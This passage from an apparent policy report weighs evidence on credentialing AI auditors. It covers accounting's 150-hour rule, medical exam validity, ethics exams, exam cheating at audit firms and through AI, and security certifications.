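An expensive AI audit course could have much the same effect as the fifth year if candidates paid for it themselves. The effect would be smaller if employers paid, but freelancers and people trying to enter the field would still be at a disadvantage.

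### Whether the extra year improved accountants

To test quality, Barrios collected the online résumés of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. Barrios then matched each CPA who was subject to the rule with others of the same sex who entered the labour market in the same year but were not subject to it. The two groups took about equally long to win promotion or become partners, and they stayed in public accounting for similar periods. The job descriptions on their résumés were also equally readable.

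The average CPA who left public accounting had spent seven years in it. Barrios's estimates are compatible with the rule shortening that time by as much as 71 days or lengthening it by as much as 217, so a large effect is unlikely. The promotion data also seem good enough to detect some real differences, because CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without.

But accountants compete for promotion, so they could all improve without being promoted faster. If a firm promotes the best three of every ten junior accountants, and a new rule makes all ten better at finding errors, the firm still promotes three. Barrios also counted promotions at other firms, which reduces this problem, but it remains if firms everywhere promote a fixed share of their staff. Readable job descriptions are an even weaker guide to whether someone can find a false entry in a company's books.

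Sutherland and colleagues looked at disciplinary records instead and found no significant difference between CPAs who entered before and after the rule. Only 0.54% of CPAs had any record of discipline, so even large changes are hard to detect. The margin of error allows for a fall in this rate of up to 0.22 percentage points, or about 40% of the average. For professional violations, such as negligence in preparing financial statements, it allows for anything from near-elimination to an increase of about a third. These records therefore cannot show that the rule failed to reduce negligence.

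Another test used nearly 8 million job advertisements from 1940 to 2000 in the *Boston Globe*, *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Employers did not become more eager to hire accountants as more states adopted the rule. But this is weak evidence about what employers thought of the fifth year. Massachusetts did not adopt the rule until 2002 and New York until 2009, so many of these employers were probably still hiring under the old rules.

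The researchers also found that 9% fewer people passed the exam on their first attempt after the rule, while 6% more passed on a later attempt. They interpreted this as a decline in quality. Part of the increase in later passes may have come from the rush before the rule took effect. Most states let people who had failed under the old requirement retake the exam for 18 months without the extra courses, so some of those who passed later were never subject to the rule.

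Even so, the evidence for requiring a fifth year is weak. The requirement reduced the number of strong candidates, and several measures show no clear improvement in those who remained. A small improvement in audit quality is still possible, but Barrios did not find the better retention and communication that the rule's supporters had predicted.

### Letting accountants work across state lines

States have also removed a licensing barrier. A CPA who wanted to serve clients in another state once had to apply for permission there, pay a fee and sometimes take more courses. States introduced mobility laws at different times. These laws let a CPA licensed in one state work in another without this paperwork, according to AICPA & CIMA, an international accounting body.

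Cascino, Tamayo and Vetter (2021), in *Labor Market Effects of Spatial Licensing Requirements*, compared states before and after these laws. Accountants' wages fell, especially for senior CPAs, and so did prices for accounting services. Employment did not change, and the researchers found no decline in service quality. The wage effects came from smaller firms, and prices fell mainly at local firms, which suggests that the old barriers had protected these firms from competition.

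This is good evidence against making qualified people apply twice, but not against licensing itself, because everyone who crossed a state line already had a licence and had passed the same national exam. AI auditors have no common exam, so a state that accepted another state's registration would have no similar assurance of their skill. If California and Illinois adopted the same practical test, they could accept each other's results and probably reduce the price of audits without reducing their quality.

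### Why states have moved away from the rule

Fortune (2023) reported that the AICPA was still defending a national standard and opposed some states' attempts to weaken their requirements, because differing rules might make it harder for CPAs to work across state lines. In the same article, Guylaine Saint Juste, who led the National Association of Black Accountants, put the average price of the extra year at $14,000 and called it a burden for many people.

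The AICPA changed its position within two years. In 2025, it and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) added a new route to their model law, which states can copy. The older routes require one year of experience and either a graduate degree in accounting or a bachelor's degree plus 30 credit hours (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). The new route usually replaces the extra year of study with a second year of experience (CFO Dive, *Tracking CPA licensure paths*). Candidates on every route must pass the exam.

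By 2026, 38 states had changed their laws or rules and ten more were working on it, according to the trade publication CFO Brew. In June, *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (Hagy, 2026) described the overhaul as nearly finished. Missouri's governor signed a bill in July (Hagy, 2026, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*), and Washington, D.C.'s mayor signed one in August that still had to go through congressional review (Hagy, 2026, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*). Florida, the first state to adopt the 150-hour rule, ended its 2026 legislative session without passing a change.

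States acted mainly because they wanted more accountants. Slack-Jorgensen (2026) reported that concerns about the accounting workforce prompted the changes in West Virginia and Nebraska. Accounting Today's *AICPA, NASBA approve CPA licensure model legislation* quoted Susan Coffey, a senior AICPA executive, on removing "outdated barriers" and keeping CPAs mobile. The model law lets people who held a licence at the end of 2024 keep working across state lines, even if their qualifications differ from the new standard.

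The rule may also have made accounting less attractive by making it harder to leave. In *Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos*, Le and Shah (2026) studied how changes in the amount and type of education required of CPAs affected their pay and ability to change occupation. Specialised education can reduce the extra pay that someone expects from a CPA licence, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Le thinks letting people substitute experience for courses may help them change jobs and give them more bargaining power.

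Both routes to a licence take six years, but the new one requires four years of study and two of work instead of five of study and one of work. Candidates on the new route therefore spend the fifth year doing the job and earning a salary instead of paying tuition. AI audit credentials could likewise accept a year of supervised audits in place of a course. That year would be better evidence of competence if someone checked how many faults the candidate found, since a candidate can repeat the same mistakes all year.

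Researchers will now be able to study the effect of relaxing the 150-hour rule, but that effect will be harder to isolate than the one Barrios studied. States adopted the rule over 32 years, but most relaxed it within about two. Few states will soon be left for comparison, and any change in the quality of new accountants could be due to other things that happened at the same time, including the spread of AI.

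### What these results mean for AI auditors

The studies of the 150-hour rule compare a strict licence with a slightly looser one. Everyone in Barrios's résumé data had a degree and had passed the CPA exam. Even if a fifth year of university added nothing, the exam could still have been very useful, and these data don't show how well unlicensed people would have audited public companies. The studies therefore don't support the claim that AI auditors should need no qualifications.

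These natural experiments are more relevant to decisions that issuers and regulators make after a credential exists. ISACA may consider raising its requirement of ten hours of AI education a year, and California may consider requiring a degree or a set number of courses. The accounting evidence suggests that such requirements will deter some good people, and that hours of study with no specified content are unlikely to improve the rest. This evidence is much less relevant to a practical test in which candidates must find faults, because the fifth year of study required of accountants included no such test.

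Reduced entry is the result most likely to carry over to AI auditing, where it could do more harm because the occupation is small. There are hundreds of thousands of CPAs, so a company that loses one potential auditor can find another. But if only 12 independent people in a country can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a new requirement drives away 15% of them, about two will leave. Their clients may have to wait months for an audit or hire someone who lacks that skill.

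Where the law requires an audit, as in Illinois, restricting who can work as an auditor would probably raise fees more and reduce the number of audits less than in an ordinary market. Corporate buyers can interview an audit team before hiring it, so they may learn little more from a credential, but the public cannot make the same enquiries.

AI auditing also has few established practitioners to exempt from a new rule. Accountants could impose a fifth year of study on newcomers because most of the profession already had licences. An AI licence that exempted current auditors might exempt most of the people whose skill is in doubt.

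It will also be hard to run a study like these on AI auditors. California will start requiring registration for some audits in 2029, so in principle a researcher could compare audits there with audits in other states. But an AI model is usually the same in every state, and one audit may cover them all. Developers may also change their models, auditors and safety rules in the year the register begins.

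The small number of auditors makes disciplinary records nearly useless for this purpose. If 200 people registered and misconduct came to light as rarely as it does among CPAs, about one of them would be disciplined over their entire careers. Even if a credential halved the number of serious mistakes, the effect would not be detectable in those records. A measure that produces a result for every auditor, such as the share of known faults each one finds in a test system, would need far fewer people to detect a difference.

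## Whether examination results predict performance at work

An exam produces a score for every candidate, so ISACA and IAPP hold data on far more people than any disciplinary record covers. Those scores would be useful to clients if they predicted how well someone audits, which researchers call predictive validity. Nobody appears to have measured this for an AI audit exam, but there is good evidence on exams in medicine and some on exams in finance.

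### Why exams can look worse than they are

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, r, between exam scores and later performance. It is 0 if scores don't predict performance at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. A client who always hires the higher-scoring of two candidates gets the better auditor half the time if r = 0 and about two-thirds of the time if r = 0.5.

In a licensed occupation, researchers can only observe the work of people who passed. Those people have similar scores, which makes it harder to see whether scores matter. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, its effect is

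r among those who passed = r × s ÷ √(1 − r² + r²s²)

where s is the spread of scores among those who passed, divided by the spread among all candidates. Suppose r is 0.5 for all candidates and the exam passes the top 30%. Then s is about 0.51, and r among those who passed is only 0.28. A researcher who studied only licence holders would conclude that the exam was a much weaker predictor than it is.

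*Pediatric residency milestone performance* compared trainee doctors' scores on a national licensing exam with ratings from their supervisors at a hospital in Pittsburgh, and found that the scores did not predict the ratings. Restriction of range may explain this result. The programme had already selected its trainees, at most 30 a year, so the weakest candidates were missing from the data. But restriction of range does not explain every low correlation, because an exam that has nothing to do with the job will also show one.

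When a credential is voluntary, as ISACA's AAIA is, people who fail the exam can still audit AI systems, which makes it easier to test whether exam scores predict performance at work. ISACA has the scores of everyone who took the exam. It could ask all of them, including those who failed, to audit the same test system, and publish the correlation between exam scores and audit performance.

### Doctors' scores and patients' deaths

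The best evidence that a written exam can predict important results comes from American hospitals. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay) who finished their training between 2016 and 2018. It links their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification exam to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people.

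One study compared doctors within the same hospital, adjusting for patient characteristics and doctors' years of experience. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of the top scorers were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within a week.

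The differences were smaller or absent over the longer period of 30 days. Deaths were 3.5% lower among the top scorers' patients, and readmissions did not differ significantly. This is plausible, because a hospitalist has less influence over what happens to patients after they go home.

Supervisors' ratings, by contrast, did not predict any of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so the ratings may have some value that the study could not detect. Even so, clients might learn less than they expect from an AI audit credential that replaced its exam with a supervisor's approval.

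Supervisors seem to notice some things that exams miss. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, doctors whose supervisors had rated them highly for professionalism and communication later received better reviews from patients. AI auditors also need to communicate well, but a client who enjoys working with an auditor may not know what the auditor overlooked.

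When an issuer tries to validate an exam, the result can depend greatly on which outcome it compares scores with. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review of research on the American medical licensing exam, found that in family medicine, scores predicted results on later exams but not supervisors' ratings. If ISACA showed that AAIA scores predict scores on another multiple-choice exam, this might only mean that some people are good at multiple-choice exams.

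There are three reasons to be careful about applying Gray and colleagues' result to AI auditors. Gray works for the board that runs the exam, and the board has an interest in showing that the exam is useful. The doctors had taken the exam only a few years before the researchers measured their patients' outcomes, so the study doesn't show how well a score predicts performance a decade later. And an exam for AI auditors has to test methods that practitioners still disagree about, whereas a medical exam can draw on a large body of established knowledge.

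The result weakens the objection that the AI credentials can't predict performance at work because they rely on written exams. A written exam can predict performance in a practical job, even if candidates don't have to treat a patient to pass it. The AAIA and AIGP might also predict performance, but their issuers would have to show this for each exam.

### Ethics questions and misconduct

The content of an exam may also affect how people behave after they pass. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied a change to an American exam for investment advisers, in which questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50% of the exam in 2010. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) lists financial ratios, types of risk and the present value of money among the later exam's technical topics.

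*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had taken different versions of an exam. Those who had taken the version with more ethics questions were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. For example, if 2% of advisers who took the newer version, which had fewer ethics questions, committed misconduct, about 1.5% of those who took the older version would have done so. The difference also appeared in cases of fraud, theft or deception, according to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a summary of research covering nearly 1.2 million people. Advisers know that theft is wrong without studying the rules, so the researchers concluded that the exam had changed attitudes as well as knowledge.

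Another change to the exams could have affected the comparison. The pass mark for a related exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5% to 72% on January 1, 2010, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010). If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, one would expect the later group, being more carefully selected, to behave better, but it behaved worse. A bigger concern is that the two groups entered the industry at different times, one before or during the financial crisis, and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

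This study is about honesty, so it provides little evidence on whether an exam can identify people who are good at finding faults. It does suggest that an AI audit exam could make auditors more willing to report the faults they find. But the exam in the study had the most effect on the least experienced advisers, and little or none on those who had worked in the industry for several years or had already committed misconduct. It also had less effect at firms where misconduct was common. ISACA admits only people who already have an audit or accounting credential, so ethics questions may come too late to affect many of its candidates.

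### Intelligence tests and audit quality

A Swedish study comes closer to auditing, though it used intelligence tests instead of a professional exam. It covered 407 lead auditors and the accounts they approved between 2000 and 2009, according to Aalto University's *Auditing is about teamwork*. The auditors had taken the tests before their military service, usually long before they led an audit.

*IQ and audit quality* (Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues, 2019) found that auditors with higher IQ scores judged more accurately whether a client was likely to go out of business, and that their clients paid higher fees. It found weaker evidence that their clients were less likely to use accounting adjustments that inflate profits.

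Audit firms have detailed manuals and do the work in teams, but Aalto University reports that quality varies even more between individual auditors than between firms. If the same is true of AI audits, a client will learn less from a firm's accreditation than from finding out who will lead the audit.

The study does not show that intelligence caused the better audits. *Yes, an Auditor's IQ Score Really Matters* (Kallunki, Niemi and Nilsson, 2015) discusses related research on whether smarter auditors have more important clients. If they do, some of the difference in audit quality could come from the clients. The result also raises a problem for sellers of AI audit exams. Scores might predict good audits only because able people do well on most exams, in which case a client could learn as much from an auditor's mathematics degree.

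### What a pass leaves out

Gray and colleagues compared high scores with low ones, but clients of AI auditors usually see only that someone passed. Suppose candidates find 50% of the faults in a system on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that this share correlates with exam scores at r = 0.5. If the top half pass and receive the same certificate, they will find about 56% of faults on average. The quarter of them with the highest scores will find about 62%, and the quarter with the lowest will find about 51%, barely more than the average for all candidates.

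An issuer could fix this cheaply by letting holders publish a verified score. Broad bands would be better than exact numbers, because clients might put too much weight on small differences. The issuer should also report the number of attempts, since a high score on the fourth attempt may partly reflect familiarity with the exam.

### Cheating at audit firms

Exam results don't usefully predict performance at work if candidates copy the answers, and auditors at the largest accounting firms have done this repeatedly. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, for cheating on exams and using stolen information about upcoming inspections. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes auditors who emailed their answers to colleagues, and partners who got answers from subordinates.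 Some auditors changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and at times passed with less than 25% of answers correct, which is about what random guessing would score on questions with four options.

Some of these tests were part of training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures. California's accountancy board imposed a further $1.3 million penalty and a 30-day suspension, but put the suspension on hold during three years of probation (California Board of Accountancy, 2020). The same board will investigate accountants who break California's new rules on AI audits.

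Almost 50 EY employees shared answers to an ethics exam for CPAs, and hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses, according to Bloomberg News' *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters*. EY paid a $100 million penalty in 2022, the SEC's largest against an audit firm. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) adds that the firm misled investigators about what it knew.

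The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of American public companies, found similar behaviour in the Netherlands. Ho reports in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* that more than 500 professionals at KPMG Netherlands cheated between 2017 and 2022. The PCAOB (2024) fined the firm $25 million, its largest fine ever, and permanently barred the former head of the firm's audit practice from working for the firms the PCAOB oversees. In June 2025, the PCAOB (2025) fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million after finding that hundreds of people at each had shared answers.

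These cases mostly involved tests that firms gave their own staff, so they are not evidence that people cheat on the main CPA exam. They raise more concern about credential renewal, which depends on similar courses. AAIA holders, for instance, renew by reporting hours of education. The cases also show that a profession's code of ethics does not reliably stop its members from cheating, even on ethics tests.

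Candidates for IT certifications can often buy leaked questions online. Suppose an exam draws 90 four-option questions from a bank of 300, and a candidate has memorised the answers to 200 of them. On average, the candidate will recognise 60 questions and guess 7 or 8 of the other 30 correctly, scoring about 75% without understanding the subject. Issuers can limit this by replacing questions often, but that costs money.

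Even a good exam loses much of its value if enough people cheat. In the earlier example, 77% of those who passed the sharper exam were competent. If a third of the incompetent candidates cheat and always pass, that share falls to 46%. Clients would then pay only about $57,000 for an audit by a credential holder, and competent auditors who could earn $60,000 elsewhere would leave.

### Using AI to pass

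AI lets a candidate cheat without leaked questions or a colleague's help. In 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted to cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI. According to Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*, he answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage and scored 663 out of 800 in the written second stage, higher than any other candidate.

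He used the same method in the Korean CPA exam but did not pass, according to *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring* (Park, 2026). This is weak evidence that AI cannot pass the exam, because the hidden camera may have taken bad pictures or he may have run out of time.

Auditors have also used AI on their firms' internal tests. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training materials to an AI tool to answer questions in a course about using AI, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). The firm had caught more than two dozen staff using AI in internal exams that financial year. Australia's corporate regulator said audit firms do not have to report such misconduct, and that partners are responsible for reporting themselves to their professional bodies; a client would therefore be unlikely to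 learn of it.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), the world's largest accounting body, has ended most remote exams in response to cheating. Its chief executive said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). Since March 2026, candidates have had to sit exams at a centre unless their country has none, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. One diploma, in sustainability, is also exempt.

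Exam centres make cheating harder but exclude some honest candidates. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes students who said that Northern Ireland has only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall have none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. Centres also need to search for devices, since an invigilator who only watches for notes and phones can miss a miniature camera. An AI credential whose candidates can take the exam at home deserves less trust than one whose candidates must take it at a well-run centre, even if the questions are identical.

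### Knowledge that AI makes cheap

Even if an issuer eliminates cheating, its exam could become less useful because auditors can ask an AI model for facts while they work. Suppose one auditor knows 90% of the rules relevant to an audit and another knows 60%. If AI correctly supplies nine-tenths of the rules each lacks, they will have 99% and 96%. They would differ by 30 percentage points on an exam without AI, but by only 3 at work.

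Gray and colleagues' data end in 2019, before doctors had these AI tools, so the link between exam scores and patient deaths may be weaker today. It could also be stronger, because a doctor or auditor who knows the subject is more likely to notice when an AI model gives a wrong answer and to think of the right question to ask. In New York City's worked example, AI can calculate every impact ratio in seconds, but somebody still has to ask who the 250 missing applicants were, or check that the AI has addressed this.

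Employers may already expect to need fewer people for routine work. Researchers at the Korean Accounting Association estimated that AI could reduce accounting firms' demand for audit staff by about 10% over the next three to five years, according to Park. The estimate does not show which skills will keep their value, but it suggests a problem for training. Koreans who pass the CPA exam must complete a year of practical training before they can practise, and in September 2026, 723 of them had not yet registered with a training provider. An exam cannot replace this experience, and fewer people will get it if AI takes over junior auditors' work.

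An exam could let candidates use AI and give them problems that remain hard with it. That would be closer to the job, and the issuer would not need to search for hidden phones. But if the AI can solve the problems alone, everyone will pass, so the issuer would first have to test each exam on the latest models and discard the questions they answer correctly. Realistic systems with known faults would suit this approach better than multiple-choice questions.

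### How quickly a pass goes out of date

A score shows what someone knew on exam day. If 15% of an AI syllabus goes out of date each year, 61% of it will be current after three years and 38% after six. In those six years, an AAIA holder could have renewed twice without taking another exam. The real rate is unknown and will vary by topic. Principles of independence change slowly, while methods of testing models can change within months. Groves and colleagues' interviewee said that few of the methods for earlier generative models carry over to AI agents.

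Medicine offers an alternative to renewing credentials by attendance. The American Board of Internal Medicine runs a continuing test of knowledge, which more than 4,000 hospitalists took in 2022 and 2023, according to ABIM (2025). Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays, according to the ACEHP Almanac. The board's researchers also took part in this study. It did not compare doctors who took the test with doctors who didn't, so it does not show that repeated testing improves care. It does suggest that patients and employers can learn something from a recent score that they cannot learn from proof of attendance.

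ISACA or IAPP could send credential holders a few questions every month about newly discovered faults and testing methods. This would be cheap and would keep the syllabus current, but holders could have an AI model answer the questions. A short supervised exam every year or two would be more reliable, though it would cost more and might drive away some of the experienced people the field needs.

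## Certification in cybersecurity and software engineering

Security testers do much the same work as technical AI auditors, searching a complicated system for faults that nobody has pointed out to them. They can take multiple-choice exams like ISACA's AAIA or practical exams in which they break into computers. The US military has required certifications for many security jobs since the 2000s, so there is some experience of what happens when a credential becomes compulsory.

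### Knowledge exams and practical exams

ISC2, a non-profit association, issues the best-known security certification, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). The exam covers most of the field, from encryption to the physical security of buildings, and full certification normally requires five years of relevant work. ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) also requires an exam and work experience. Neither certification requires candidates to show an examiner that they can find a fault in a working system.

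Employers can misread broad credentials such as the CISSP. In *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications* (Hoover, 2010), Hord Tipton, then the head of ISC2, said people think the CISSP "means you're expert in everything, but we don't sell it that way".

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam, from the training company OffSec, is practical. Candidates have almost 24 hours to break into several computers and another day to write a report on how they did it. They prove each break-in by submitting the contents of a file that only a successful intruder could read, which leaves little room for disputes about marking. CREST, an international body that began in Britain, also uses practical exams for its more advanced testers and accredits the firms that employ them.

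Even a practical exam differs from real work, because candidates know that the target can be broken into. A candidate who has found nothing after ten hours will keep looking, but a tester at a bank can't tell whether anything is left to find. An OSCP candidate also needs only one working route into a computer, while an auditor should find every serious fault. An AI audit exam modelled on the OSCP would therefore have to penalise missed faults and false alarms, and should include some systems with no serious faults.

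### Who finds the most faults

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers for *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

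This weakens the case for credentials that rely partly on years of experience, such as the CISSP and CISA. But with only 30 reviewers, a correlation has to be about 0.36 or higher to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. Thirty reviewers of one application are also too few to settle whether certified reviewers find more faults than others.

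An auditor also has to judge how serious each fault is. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared how people with different amounts of security education and experience rated the severity of software vulnerabilities on a standard scale. Each person's particular combination of skills mattered more than their formal education or years of experience. Only 19 of the participants were professionals.

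Testers attribute much of their skill to practice. In the interviews for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), they traced their intuition to earlier tests, hacking competitions and time spent building similar software. People can be wrong about where their skills come from, but this account is consistent with the two experiments. An issuer would learn more by asking how many systems a candidate has tested than by asking how long they have worked in security, since someone with ten years in the field may have spent most of that time writing policies.

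The most realistic comparison comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university network of roughly 8,000 computers. Each person found between 3 and 13 real vulnerabilities. Together they found 49 different ones, so even the most productive testers found only about a quarter of the total. Most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that a client might gain more from hiring a second tester than from replacing the first with a better one.

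Lin and colleagues asked participants about their certifications, but ten people are too few to test whether certified testers did better. The results do show that a client might learn little from knowing that a tester passed an exam. All ten participants found at least one critical vulnerability, so they would all have passed an exam that required a single serious break-in, although their total scores ranged from 25 to 111.

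Those scores also depended on what the researchers chose to reward. They gave extra credit for technically difficult discoveries, and the top-ranked tester did best on that measure. The third-ranked of the ten testers had found the most severe set of weaknesses, and a client who mainly wanted to fix the most dangerous ones might have preferred that person. Whoever designs a practical exam for AI auditors will also have to choose what to reward.

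Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the network. The best agent outscored nine of the ten professionals, but 18% of its reports were false alarms, whereas eight of the professionals reported no false alarms. AI models have improved considerably since then, so a practical exam for auditors may now need to test whether they can direct and check an AI agent.

Two of the agents give a reason to be wary of exams made up of short puzzles. Both used the same model, GPT-5, but with different software to organise its work. They solved 49% and 46% of a standard set of hacking puzzles, but scored 53 and 19 on the real network. Each agent had only one run on the network, and people may differ from AI agents in this respect, but candidates who do equally well on isolated puzzles could also differ greatly in how well they manage a long audit.

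### What a pay premium shows

Employers often ask for certifications in job advertisements, and Hoover reported in 2010 that many government jobs already required them. Salary surveys, some run by the organisations that issue the certificates, commonly find that certified security workers earn more than uncertified ones. Issuers advertise this, but higher pay does not prove greater skill.

Suppose certified testers earn $130,000 on average and others earn $110,000. If the certified group has five more years of experience, and each year adds $3,000 to a tester's pay, experience accounts for $15,000 of the $20,000 difference. Part of the remaining $5,000 may come from contracts that require certified staff. An employer who needs a CISSP holder to win a government contract will pay extra for one even if an uncertified applicant would do better work.

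A better study would follow people's pay before and after they pass. That would control for lasting differences in ability, but it would still measure what employers believe about the certificate. Employers may also find a certificate useful because requiring one can reduce 400 applications to 60, which saves time even if it excludes some of the best candidates.

### The dispute over professionalising security

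*A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity: Technical Proficiency Matters*, a 2010 report by a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the US had too few people with technical security skills. According to SC Media, the report called existing certification programmes "inadequate" and said they created a "dangerously false sense of security" because they did not always make people better at dealing with risks.

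The report called for more rigorous credentials. One of its two lead authors later wrote in FedTech (2014) that early credentials had relied on "knowledge testing and unmonitored experience", a description that also fits ISACA's AAIA.

Some security researchers thought the commission's remedy was worse than the problem. Zalewski (2010), in *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*, agreed that existing certifications probably deserved criticism, but found it bizarre to use this as an argument for a federally run certification programme. Dan Geer, a member of the commission, replied that he did not like certification but that it was coming. He wrote that demand for security experts exceeded supply, which increased the share of charlatans.

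Geer's diagnosis fits AI auditing, where new laws are creating demand faster than people can learn the work. But as Berk and van Binsbergen's model shows, removing charlatans does not create more skilled people. A credential would help more if it came with training, or if it led skilled model testers to become auditors in the hope of better pay.

A committee of the US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, examined cybersecurity in 2013 and concluded that it was too broad and diverse to treat as a single profession. One person involved told Ballenstedt, a journalist at Nextgov, that "when an occupation professionalizes, it erects barriers to entry". In *Cybersecurity not ready for professionalization*, the committee's co-chair Diana Burley pointed out that technologies, threats and defences were changing rapidly.

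### The 2013 criteria applied to AI auditing

The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) advises governments to professionalise an occupation only when it has well-defined and stable characteristics, when its workforce has shown deficiencies that professionalisation could remedy, and when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The committee divided these conditions into smaller parts, and AI auditing can be judged on each.

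**Stable knowledge and skills.** Technical evaluation does not meet this condition, because its methods are still changing too quickly. Process auditing comes closer.

"AI auditor" can mean someone who calculates impact ratios, inspects a company's records, or tries to get a model to write malware. The British consortium is still drawing up its skills framework, so it is too early to say where the boundaries between these roles lie.

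People who audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 can progress from auditor to lead auditor, but model testers, who often come from research or software engineering, have no comparable progression.

Accountants and ISACA members have codes of conduct, and the British consortium is writing a voluntary one. No code yet covers everyone who audits AI, but this gap is probably the easiest to fill, because most auditors would agree that they should disclose conflicts of interest and report what they find.

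Interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study complained about the quality of audits, but nobody has measured how many faults AI auditors typically miss. An exam would help only with skill, and until someone measures this, a government can't tell whether auditors mainly need more skill, more time or better access to the systems.

A compulsory credential would be risky while there are so few skilled model testers, because it could keep some of them out. A voluntary one would do less harm unless laws or large clients began to require it.

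The committee asked whether a credential's information about candidates is worth the risk that employers will trust it too much. A more accurate label would reduce that risk. For example, "passed a written exam on AI governance in 2026" would mislead fewer clients than "certified AI auditor".

A certification standard may be out of date by the time experts agree on it, or it may discourage practitioners from learning anything it does not test. Both risks are high for model testing. For example, if an exam rewarded auditors for trying a fixed list of harmful prompts, auditors would have less reason to develop better ways to provoke harmful behaviour.

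By these criteria, it is too early to license technical AI evaluators, but people who audit management processes are closer to being ready for licensing. The criteria still allow voluntary exams for both groups, and a good practical exam would supply the missing evidence about deficiencies. However, governments that wait for the methods to settle will have to rely on untested auditors in the meantime.

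Britain has gone further than the US towards making cybersecurity a profession. The UK Cyber Security Council received a royal charter in 2022 and can award professional titles, the highest of which is chartered. Because its standards differ by specialism, a chartered security tester and a chartered risk manager have shown different skills. Experienced practitioners review evidence of an applicant's past work and interview them. This shows more about how someone works than a multiple-choice exam would, but applicants choose their own examples and can't include faults they failed to notice.

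### The Pentagon's certification rules

In 2005, the Pentagon published a manual, known as 8570, that required people in many of its security jobs to hold a commercial certification from an approved list, which included the CISSP and CISA. This guaranteed demand for the certifications regardless of how well they measured skill. No published study appears to have tested whether the rule made military networks more secure.

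The Pentagon has since replaced its 8570 policy with 8140, which sets requirements for each job role. The new policy accepts certain degrees or training courses instead of a certification, and it also requires people to qualify on the job. A supervisor can see whether someone is able to secure a particular network, which an outside exam cannot test. AI audit firms could similarly have an experienced auditor check a new certificate holder's first few audits.

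### Certified assessors for defence contractors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is closer to a mandatory AI audit, because outside assessors check private companies. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. They have mostly reported their own compliance, but CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes a 2022 inspection of ten research contractors, all of which had violated the requirements. Under CMMC, many contractors would instead need a certificate from an authorised assessment firm every three years.

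An assessor must first qualify as a "certified professional" and then obtain a further certification. A lead assessor also needs five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. ISACA took over certifying these assessors in 2026.

The number of certified assessors rose by about three-quarters in eight months. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August 2026, there were over 110 firms and over 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the firms. The number of AI auditors is unlikely to grow as quickly, because training people to check 110 written requirements is probably much faster than training them to find unknown faults in an AI model.

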